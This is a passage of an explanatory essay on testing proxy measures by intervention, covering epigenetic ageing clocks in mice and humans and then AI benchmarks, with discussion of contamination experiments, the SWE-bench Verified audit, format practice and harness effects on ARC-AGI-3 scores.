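After five passes and no failures, the clock could still be wrong about almost half of all treatments, since the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 straight passes. Nobody has that many life-extending treatments to test, as the Interventions Testing Program has found only 14 drugs or combinations that work in at least one sex. A single failure raises the bound from 14% to 22% in a set of 20 tests, and from 45% to 66% in a set of five.

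The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of treatments that share a mechanism are not. Acarbose and canagliflozin both limit blood sugar, though canagliflozin does so by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. Miller, Harrison and colleagues tested canagliflozin partly because acarbose had worked, and they argue in *Canagliflozin extends life span in genetically heterogeneous male but not female mice* (2020) that both drugs lengthen life by lowering the peaks in blood glucose after meals. If so, a clock that responds to lower glucose peaks will pass both tests, and the second pass adds almost no evidence. Counting the two drugs as one leaves four tests, which raises the bound to 53%.

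Twenty drugs from four classes amount to only four tests if all the drugs in a class give the same result. A drug with a new mechanism is therefore a more valuable test than another drug from a class already tested. Even then, the bound applies only to future treatments that resemble the ones tested.

### Side effects that treatments share

Chance is an easy explanation to rule out. It is harder to rule out a clock that consistently tracks the wrong thing, such as body weight. Bayes' theorem shows how a test result should change the odds between two explanations:

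new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the clock tracks ageing ÷ probability of the result if it tracks weight)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the odds start at 1 to 1, that five life-extending treatments all cause weight loss as well, and that either kind of clock would respond to each treatment 90% of the time. The probability of five passes is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. They would stay there even after fifty such treatments. Compared with a clock that moves at random, the same five passes have a likelihood ratio of about 19, so they are evidence against random movement even though they don't help rule out a clock that tracks weight.

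A treatment that reduces weight without lengthening life can separate the two explanations. Miller and colleagues gave canagliflozin to about 150 male and 150 female mice from 7 months of age. The treated females were 17% to 19% lighter than untreated ones, but their median survival rose by only 1%, which was not significant. The treated males were 5% to 8% lighter in middle age, and their median survival rose by 14%. A clock that tracks weight should respond more strongly in females, while one that tracks ageing should respond only in males.

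Suppose a weight clock has a 90% chance of responding in the females and an ageing clock has a 10% chance of responding by mistake. If the clock being tested does not respond, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the odds move from even to 9 to 1 in favour of ageing. If it does respond, they move to 9 to 1 in favour of weight. This treatment is more informative than the other five together, and a second, independent treatment with the same result would raise the odds to 81 to 1.

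Canagliflozin can also help test other explanations. Miller and colleagues found that in mice aged 20 to 22 months, the drug had reduced fat mass by 41% in females but had not changed it in males, and had improved blood glucose control in both sexes. Four kinds of clock should therefore give four different patterns.

| What the clock tracks | Expected change in treated males | Expected change in treated females |
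|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Lower reading | None |
| Body weight | Slightly lower reading | Much lower reading |
| Fat mass | None | Lower reading |
| Glucose control | Lower reading | Lower reading |

This works only if the drug leaves ageing unchanged in females, which is uncertain because the drug may also harm them in a way that hides a benefit. *Canagliflozin retards age-related lesions in heart, kidney, liver, and adrenal gland* cites a study in which the drug modestly increased the number or size of benign tumours in female mice of a tumour-prone strain.

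The odds calculation can include this doubt. If there is a 30% chance that canagliflozin does slow ageing in females, the odds in favour of ageing when a clock shows no response are 6.6 to 1, not far below 9 to 1. But if the clock responds, the odds in favour of weight are only 2.6 to 1. So when it is uncertain whether an intervention leaves ageing unchanged, a lack of response is still useful evidence for a clock, but a response is a poor reason to reject it.

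### The mix of blood cells

Treatments can change things other than ageing and weight. Many alter the mix of cells in blood, which human clocks mostly use. Jonkman, Dekkers and colleagues (2022), in *Functional genomics analysis identifies T and NK cell activation as a driver*, studied 3,132 people using four clocks trained on chronological age. They looked for genes whose activity correlated with methylation at the clocks' sites, and found many that are involved in the work of T cells, a type of immune cell. T cells are naive until a target such as a virus activates them, and naive cells become scarcer with age.

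Jonkman and colleagues applied the clocks to sorted cells and found that naive cells had estimated ages up to 40 years lower than activated cells from the same donor. A clock is a weighted sum, so its reading for a blood sample is roughly an average over the cells in it. If the difference is 40 years, replacing 5% of the sample's cells, from activated to naive, would lower the reading by two years without any change inside a cell. *Variations in Innate Immune Cell Subtypes Correlate with Epigenetic Clocks* reports that people with more naive T cells also have lower readings on the newer clocks GrimAgeV2 and DunedinPACE.

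Losing naive cells is part of how the immune system ages, so a clock should arguably respond to it. Adjusting for the cell mix may therefore remove real information along with the error. The adjusted result is still worth reporting, because a drug can change the number of naive cells in the blood for reasons unrelated to ageing.

The cell mix also varies with the time of day. In *Epigenetic age oscillates during the day*, Koncevičius, Nair and colleagues (2024) analysed white blood cells taken from a healthy 52-year-old man every three hours for three days. Of 17 clocks, 13 showed a significant daily cycle, with the oldest readings around noon and the youngest around midnight. Horvath's clock ranged from 55.3 to 58.5 years. GrimAge varied by about two years, more than twice the falls of 0.66 and 0.86 years reported after lifestyle programmes.

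That result came from only one man, but the team found a similar pattern in 32 pairs of samples from another study. Between 12:45 and 16:15 on the same day, the average reading fell on 15 of the 17 clocks, nine of them significantly. If a trial took its first samples at midday and its last in the late afternoon, participants could therefore appear younger at the end whatever the treatment did. A control group with the same appointment times would reveal the error.

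### Composite scores

Many clocks combine several parts, so a large change in one part can look like a small change in all of them. If a score is the average of ten parts, it falls by two years whether every part falls by two years or one part falls by 20 and the rest stay the same. Only the first pattern suggests a general slowing of ageing.

Researchers who publish only a clock's total hide how its parts changed. Sehgal and colleagues examined both in their 51 human studies. PCGrimAge includes an estimate of cystatin C, a blood protein that doctors use to check the kidneys. On their common scale, this estimate fell by 0.14 on average, nearly twice as much as PCGrimAge itself. A treatment that affected mainly cystatin C could therefore lower the total with little effect on the other parts. After gastric bypass surgery, the metabolic part of SystemsAge fell by 0.43, but none of the newer,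 more reliable clocks fell significantly, so the totals alone would have missed this change.

### Regression to the mean and measurement noise

The way a trial selects participants can make a predictor seem to respond to treatment when it hasn't. Suppose a trial recruits people whose readings are high for their age, by six years on average. Some of them do differ from their peers, but others just had an unusually high reading that day. If a person's readings on two occasions correlate at 0.75, the group's second reading will be about 4.5 years high for their age, a fall of 1.5 years without any treatment. With a correlation of 0.5, the fall is three years. Researchers can subtract this effect, called regression to the mean, if they recruit everyone in the same way and randomly assign some of them to a control group.

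Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) report in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* that noise can make repeated tests of the same person differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years on the original clocks. The typical difference is 0.3 to 0.8 years on the PC versions, which use broad patterns across 78,464 sites to reduce the effect of errors at any one site.

Noise makes a positive result less trustworthy, even though it does not make a properly conducted test give false positives more often, because the test allows for the spread in the data. Borrus and colleagues simulated trials of 200 people and found that clocks with steadier readings detected smaller true effects. They conclude that noise hides real effects and does not create false ones, which is correct for a single test. But suppose that 15% of candidate treatments work, and that any clock falsely shows a fall in biological age for 2.5% of the others.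 About a third of a noisy clock's positive results will be false if it detects 30% of the effective treatments, compared with 15% for a steadier clock that detects 80% of them.

### Findings that depend on one clock

The more clocks a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will change significantly by chance. With 12 independent clocks and the usual 5% threshold, a treatment that does nothing has a 46% chance of changing at least one of them significantly. Real clocks overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a team that reports only its one significant clock can still badly mislead readers.

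Borrus and colleagues looked for such cases by applying the same 12 clocks to data from earlier studies. Six were the original versions and six were more reliable ones (five PC clocks and DunedinPACE). The team compared each person's readings before and after three treatments that had appeared to lower a single clock's reading, then three harmful events that they expected to raise the readings, and finally three treatments with well-supported health benefits.

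| Treatment or event | People | Length | Clocks that changed significantly, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet, exercise and supplements | 19 | 8 weeks | None |
| Low-carbohydrate diet and exercise | 30 | 18 months | 1 fell |
| Folic acid and vitamin B12 | 14 | 2 years | 1 fell |
| Major surgery | 30 | 1 day | 9 rose |
| Radiotherapy, with or without chemotherapy | 72 | Months | 6 rose, 1 fell |
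| Infection with SARS-CoV-2 | 35 | 1 to 2 months | 4 rose |
| Mediterranean diet | 81 | 2 years | 5 fell |
| Mediterranean diet with more plants and less red meat | 87 | 2 years | 7 fell |
| Alcohol treatment programme | 24 | 3 weeks | 7 fell |

No other clock confirmed any of the first three results. In the eight-week study, even the originally published fall was no longer significant (p = 0.09). The folic acid result came from 14 women with one genotype, the subgroup in which the original study had found its effect. Ten of the other 11 clocks moved in the opposite direction.

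The preprint of the same study, by Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), covered six treatments, including a session of acupuncture and four weeks of interval training. In five of the six, exactly one clock changed significantly, always a first-generation clock, and in three of those cases it rose. Testing 12 clocks on six treatments makes 72 tests, and about 3.6 would be significant by chance alone, so five is unremarkable. After correction for multiple testing, only one of the five remained significant, a fall of 1.8 years on Hannum's clock after the low-carbohydrate diet and exercise. That fall may reflect something that only Hannum's clock detects, or it may be noise. Borrus and colleagues accept that a single result cannot show which, and would want a plausible mechanism or a second study.

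For the harmful events, by contrast, the six clocks trained on mortality or the pace of ageing rose in 16 of 18 tests, while the first-generation clocks and their PC versions rose in only 3 of 18. The team therefore propose trusting a result more when the more reliable clocks respond, when clocks trained on mortality or the pace of ageing respond, and when several clocks move in the same direction. The two Mediterranean diets and the alcohol programme met all three criteria.

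These criteria protect well against noise but poorly against the other false responses. Surgery raised the readings of nine clocks within a day, too short a time for much ageing. Adjusting for the estimated mix of blood cells shrank the typical effect of surgery by 77% and that of radiotherapy by 73%, but did not shrink the effect of infection. The effect of the diets shrank by about a third. Time of day can also produce a response that meets the criteria. Koncevičius and colleagues found that all six PC clocks they tested gave significantly younger readings in the late afternoon than at midday.

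The overlap between clocks also weakens the third criterion. In untreated people followed over time, changes in the six more reliable clocks correlated with one another at 0.61 on average. If all six are equally variable, averaging them gives only as much precision as averaging about one and a half independent clocks (6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.61)). When Borrus and colleagues test the clocks together, they sensibly account for this overlap by averaging the 12 clocks within each person before comparing people, so errors common to all the clocks add to the measured uncertainty. But a disturbance that affects everyone in the same way, such as a later appointment, would still produce a pass.

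The two diets were also arms of the same trial, so any laboratory drift could have affected both. They appear to be the two diets that Sehgal and colleagues cited as an example of a repeated finding. Borrus and colleagues say that their criteria separate biological signals from noise but do not show whether a signal is related to a longer life.

### How repeated use weakens a test

An intervention stops being held out once its results influence the choice of clock. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 worthless clocks on the same five treatments, and each clock has an even chance of being right about each treatment. The chance that at least one passes all five is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. With 100 worthless clocks it is 96%. The laboratory could then publish that clock's perfect record, although the clock would still have only an even chance of being right about the next treatment. To keep the chance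 that any of 20 worthless clocks passes every test below 5%, the laboratory would need nine independent treatments.

This selection can be unintentional. A team that abandons a clock because it misses rapamycin's effect has used rapamycin as training data, even if the regression included no treated mice. Badenoch and colleagues did something similar when they chose an algorithm by its results in the novel intervention test. Published results have the same effect across the field, because designers of new clocks know which treatments the old ones missed. Sehgal and colleagues recommended DunedinPACE and PCGrimAge based on 51 studies, so only new studies could confirm that recommendation.

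Choosing treatments by their effect on the clock can also favour drugs that mostly change something other than ageing. In the earlier example of a proxy that is the sum of ageing and an unrelated influence, differences in ageing accounted for 90% of the variation between untreated people, but ageing may account for much less of the variation in drugs' effects. Suppose that, across many candidate drugs, the standard deviation is one year for effects on ageing and two years for effects on the unrelated influence. If the two effects are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, ageing accounts for only 1² ÷ (1² + 2²), or 20%, of the variation in the clock's response. If a drug then lowers the reading by five years, on average one year of that fall comes from slower ageing and four years come from the unrelated influence.

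A company that keeps modifying a drug to lower the clock further may make this worse, since any chemical change that shifts the unrelated influence will look like progress. The tests the clock passed earlier offer little reassurance, because researchers chose those treatments for their effect on lifespan, not on the clock. To find out whether the clock still works as a screen, a laboratory would have to run lifespan studies on random samples of both the drugs selected using the clock and those rejected.

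### A minimum design

A convincing test needs treatments that lengthen life, treatments that leave it unchanged and treatments that shorten it. Researchers already have all three for mice. *End-of-life pathology in UM-HET3 mice treated with 16 α‑hydroxyestradiol or late‑start canagliflozin* reports that canagliflozin from the age of 16 months shortened the median lifespan of females by 6%, and 16α-hydroxyestradiol from 12 months shortened it by 7%, while each drug lengthened the lives of males by about 15%. A small test set for a clock that estimates biological age could look like this.

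| Treatment | Effect on median lifespan | Correct result | Fault that the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, females | +26% | Lower reading | Insensitivity |
| Acarbose, males | +22% | Lower reading | Insensitivity |
| 17α-estradiol, males | +12% | Lower reading | Insensitivity to modest effects |
| Canagliflozin from 7 months, females | No significant change | No change | A response to weight or glucose |
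| 17α-estradiol, females | No significant change | No change | A response to the drug itself |
| Fisetin, either sex | No significant change | No change | Drift between samples |
| Canagliflozin from 16 months, females | −6% | No fall | A fall after any disturbance |
| 16-hydroxyestradiol from 12 months, females | −7% | No fall | A fall after any disturbance |

In the last two rows, a predictor passes if its reading does not fall, because a drug can kill mice early without making them age faster. Even if a predictor passed all eight tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%. In practice the bound would be higher, because two of the drugs appear twice and so the results are not fully independent.

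Before calculating any readings, researchers should write down the exact version of the clock, the expected direction and rough size of each response, the number of animals and the time of day for sampling. They should also specify that a null test is passed only if the margin of error excludes a response as large as the one expected from a treatment that lengthens life. This is better than requiring only a non-significant result, which a study with three mice per group would nearly always produce. Researchers should process samples from treated and control animals together, and report the results with and without adjustment for cell mix, along with the separate parts of any composite score.

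Researchers can use other treatments to build, compare and improve clocks, but they should keep the final set apart until they have chosen a clock. Related treatments, such as canagliflozin and acarbose, should either all be in the final set or all be outside it. Ideally, someone outside the team would hold the final data and score the clock once. If the clock fails and the team revises it, the next version will need a new final set.

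## Testing AI benchmarks by changing the model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is a proxy for a model's capability, which can't be observed directly. Researchers have many more interventions for testing a benchmark than for testing an ageing clock. They can train a model on extra material, enlarge it, withhold facts from it or run it in different software, and then see how its score responds.

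Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) distinguish two accounts of it. In the first, a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure causes the scores. In the second, validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score and depends on the assumptions behind that conclusion. They adopt the second account but regard the two as complementary. Changing a model is useful under both. If capability causes the score, changing the model's capability should change the score, and other changes to the model should not.

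### Patterns of scores across models

Most validation of AI benchmarks today compares the scores of existing models without changing the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) sets out the reasoning, which comes from psychology. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlated equally well with each other, there would be no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

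The latent factor model expresses both conditions:

x = L·f + e

Here x lists one model's scores on all the benchmarks, f lists its capabilities, which are fewer than the benchmarks, and e is error. L is a table of loadings, which give the weight of each capability in each score. With two capabilities, for example, two of the rows might be

algebra score = 0.8·mathematics + 0.1·knowledge + error

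geography score = 0.1·mathematics + 0.8·knowledge + error

Researchers observe only the scores, so they estimate the loadings and capabilities from the scores of many models. Convergent validity requires every mathematics benchmark to have a positive loading on the mathematics factor. Discriminant validity requires the geography benchmark to have a lower loading on that factor than the mathematics benchmarks do.

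Large AI models do better than small ones at nearly everything, so the strongest factor in the analysis may measure little more than size. Kearns found such a factor in a large public set of benchmark results, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn produce the scores.

### Two large studies from 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the model rankings from the other 48.

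Capability benchmarks met the convergent condition but mostly failed the discriminant one. Rankings on different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent condition. Benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often had correlations with each other that were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks were poorly constructed, because a word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties.

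A shared scoring format sometimes added more to the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared subject did. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the team estimated a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When the team classified format only by whether another language model scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the contribution of subject disappeared.

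BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers of commercial models often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

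Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps, measure anything separate from general ability. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and ran the main tests on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and newer models tended to score higher on it. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under a rule that Zhu set in advance.

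In a second test, which gave a different impression, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement in squared error was small but statistically clear, at 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), although it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the gain shows that one number does not fully summarise the leaderboard, but is no evidence that economic benchmarks measure something special.

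### What correlations leave untested

These studies have the same weakness as studies that link ageing clocks to mortality in untreated people. Existing models differ in size, age, training data and practice on particular kinds of question, all at once. Zhu acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that release date is a proxy for everything that changes in newer models, including real improvement.

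Rankings also cannot reveal an error that affects every model equally. Suppose all developers train their models on a benchmark's style of question and every score rises by ten points. The benchmark now overstates what every model can do, but the order of the models and the correlations between rankings stay the same. Zhu cites a real case, a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

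*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a single capability scale, describes an attempt to detect training aimed at particular benchmarks from scores alone. The researchers estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks they thought developers had optimised for and once from others. The two estimates differed by little more than estimates from random halves of the benchmarks did. Developers may have gained little from this training, or it may have raised scores on both groups of benchmarks.

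### Changes to a model and the responses to expect

An equation from Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, shows what else can move a score:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The observed score on question i is φᵢ, and θᵢ is the model's capability on that question. The next three terms are shifts caused by the wording of the question, by settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, and by context such as standing instructions. Only εᵢ is random. Jo and Wilson argue that theories of human testing treat all errors as random, which would make them average out over many questions, whereas the errors of AI models are often systematic and do not average out.

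The interventional test changes one thing about a model and leaves the rest alone. The table shows how a valid benchmark should respond to each of five changes. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's outputs. A harness is the software that presents tasks to the model and carries out its answers.

| Change | Effect on capability | Response of a valid benchmark |
|---|---|---|
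| Training on the test items | None beyond those items | No rise; if the score rises, nobody should read it as capability |
| Practice on the task format | Little or none | Little or no rise |
| More computation in training | Higher | A rise |
| Removal of specific knowledge | Lower on tasks that need it | A fall on those tasks only |
| New harness, same weights | None in the model, perhaps some in the whole system | Depends on whether the claim is about the model or the system |

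The first two changes serve as null interventions. The middle column is partly assumed, and the experiments so far support some rows better than others.

### Training on the test items

Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Test items can therefore end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) contaminated training data deliberately. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems.

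With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing. At about 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the ceiling. The team then reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, and scores fell to near zero, the level of uncontaminated models. The models had therefore memorized the solutions rather than learned mathematics.

Two other measurements also exposed the memorisation. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The team also measured the probability that a model assigned to the reference solutions. Even one copy of the test set usually raised this probability above the estimated limit for unlimited training on clean text, although it had no visible effect on the ordinary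 score. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with at most 344 million parameters (individual weights), and the team trained only one for each combination of size and dose.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) treats contamination like a drug in a trial. Each of 2,048 new tasks is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model chooses among four values, and the right one depends on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model (trained them further on a small set of examples), giving one copy the facts for half the tasks and the other copy the facts for the rest. Every task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed copy of the same model, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

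Unexposed copies scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. It still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure of the database or program was changed.

Rewording wiped out the gains on MATH but did not do so in Singh's experiment, because the models had learned different things. The models in the MATH experiment had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned a short association between a key and a value, and every reworded task still contained the key. Testing a model on reworded questions can therefore catch memorised text but may miss a leaked fact. The size of Singh's effects will not carry over to other models, since it depends on choices such as how often each fact appeared in the training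 data (32 times in each of two formats).

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

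That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Faulty tests lower the scores of capable models, while exposure can raise scores by helping a model pass even a faulty test if it remembers the original fix. Among the highest scores, a few extra points could therefore reflect better memory as easily as better programming. Similar scoring errors occur outside SWE-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the standard software for scoring MATH gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, and worked with the software's developers to correct it.

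The audit did not measure how much exposure raised any model's score, which would take an experiment like Singh's. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the SWE-bench problems and one without, and compare their scores on those problems and on new ones. To measure the effect of the faulty tests, the developer could repair them and score the same models again. A high correlation between the old and new rankings would not prove that the repair had made the benchmark valid. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a cleaned benchmark can correlate strongly with the original simply because cleaning preserves the same models' advantages.

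### Practice on the task format

A developer can raise scores without using a single test item, by training a model on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which tests arithmetic in word problems. They fitted accuracy to

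A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ·N + r

where C is the amount of computation used in training, cₑ is the point at which accuracy begins to exceed chance, r is the accuracy from guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient θ is then the advantage of newer models over older ones that used as much computation.

Newer models scored well above older ones on both MMLU and GSM8K. Researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

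This could have been a coincidence of the models available, so the team ran a controlled version, giving practice to one copy of each older model and leaving another copy alone. The practised copies are altered models, which researchers deliberately train or edit to have a specified property. Their lead over the untouched copies resembled the lead of newer models over older ones, and it also vanished when both groups received further practice.

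| Comparison | MMLU, points | GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised older models' lead over unpractised ones | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For multiple-choice questions, there is good evidence that the gain came from the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are normally scored by which answer has the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on them in that form. When the team rewrote the same questions with the four options listed, as in MMLU, a lead of similar size appeared. Memory of particular questions is unlikely to explain this, since both versions used the same questions.

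The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics, in which case a valid benchmark should show a gain. Equal practice would remove the newer models' lead whether that lead came from familiarity with the format or from real skill that the older models also gained through practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as legitimate and propose equal practice to make comparisons fair. Researchers could find out whether practice had improved mathematical ability by testing the practised models on mathematics in a form they had not practised.

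A benchmark's format can also hide what a model knows. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model could first retrieve facts during training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 steps to become competent at multiple-choice questions phrased in the negative. Before then, a benchmark of negative questions would have missed facts the model could already supply in another form.

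### More computation in training

Training a model with more computation normally makes it more capable, so a benchmark would be suspect if scores didn't rise with computation. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, many small models scored no better than chance on MMLU until they were given practice. After practice, scores began to rise at smaller model sizes and rose more smoothly with computation. The fitted equation then explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, up from 94%. For GSM8K, the figure rose from 90% to 96%. Unfamiliarity with the format had apparently concealed differences in capability between the small models.

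That comparison is still observational, because different developers built the models. Schaeffer and colleagues came closer to an experiment by training models of several sizes with one method. But without contamination, even their largest model, with ten times as many parameters as the smallest, solved almost none of the MATH problems. A benchmark cannot register an improvement if it is far too hard for the models tested or if every model has mastered it.

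Scores that rise with computation are also weak evidence of which capability a benchmark measures. More computation improves mathematics, factual recall and reading together, so scores would also rise on a geography quiz labelled as a mathematics test. Researchers need a change that affects some capabilities more than others to detect the wrong label.

### Removing specific knowledge

One way to test a benchmark is to remove a body of knowledge, such as chemistry, from a model. The model's score should then fall on questions that require chemistry and stay the same on history questions. If both scores fell equally, that would suggest that the procedure had damaged the model generally, or that both tests measure something broader than the subjects they are named after.

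It is difficult to confirm that knowledge has been removed without relying on the benchmark. Researchers who try to erase knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning, commonly judge success by how far a benchmark score falls. This is a reasonable way to test the procedure, but using the same fall as evidence for the benchmark would be circular. The model may also keep the knowledge and lose only the ability to express it in one format. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option chemistry questions falls from 80% to 25%, the level of guessing, but it can still complete 60% of sentences that state the same facts. Anyone relying on the multiple-choice score would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

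Withholding knowledge from the start of training avoids the problem. Singh's experiment did this on a small scale by withholding half of the invented facts from each copy of a model. The copies scored at chance on the tasks that needed those facts, so the benchmark correctly detected the missing knowledge. Extending the method to a real subject, such as chemistry, would mean filtering that subject out of the training text and training two models, which takes far more computation than fine-tuning. The result would also depend on the filter, since scattered mentions of chemistry in other texts could still teach the model part of the subject.

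### A new harness around the same weights

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which a model has to discover the rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at $19,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

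The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. This retention affected the score far more than how hard the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

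Astra's weights were the same when it scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so if the score is supposed to describe the weights, the 37-point difference is a false response. In Jo and Wilson's equation, the difference belongs to the context term g(c). Ignoring that term distorts comparisons between models. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gap between the two models on that harness is 55 points, not 92.

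Sol had also done better with similar aids. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a harness that retained Sol's reasoning and compressed its conversations. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. A model's rank may therefore depend on how much it relies on a feature that the common harness lacks.

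If the score is meant to describe the whole system a customer would use, the improvement is probably real. The games were unfamiliar in both harnesses, and the system with the adapter completed more of them at lower cost. ARC Prize describes the adapter's features as general memory aids, not hints about the games. The lower score may even be the less accurate guide to the weights, because without the adapter the model loses part of its reasoning after each request. A person who could keep only brief notes between moves would also play worse than usual, and few people would call the result a measure of that person's intelligence.

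Further tests could show how general the improvement is. If the adapter also helps with long programming or research tasks outside the benchmark, the system is more broadly capable. If it helps only on ARC-AGI-3, the higher score reflects something too narrow to call capability. Short questions that need no memory would serve as a null test, since the adapter should not affect them. Until such results exist, the Standard harness is better for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, and the adapter is better for estimating what Astra can do when its developer sets it up. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. That statement is about the games, and results from either harness can't show whether it holds for other work.

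### What could stand in for lifespan

Changing a model has practical advantages over treating an animal. A lifespan study in mice takes three to four years, while the fine-tuning in these experiments needed very little computation compared with the original training. Researchers can also compare the changed model with an exact copy of the original, which is impossible with mice. They can restore the original weights afterwards and repeat the change on dozens of models.

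Ageing researchers have an outcome that everyone accepts, because a mouse's date of death does not depend on any theory of ageing. Nobody has an equivalent for the general capability of an AI model. For narrow properties, AI researchers are better placed than ageing researchers because they can set the true value themselves. Singh knew which facts each copy of the model had received, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew how many copies of MATH were in the training text. But nobody can set a model's general reasoning ability to a known value, so researchers who want to check a measure of it have to look for an outside standard.

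Human working time is one candidate. METR, a research organisation, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, start from a version of METR's method in which a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes follows

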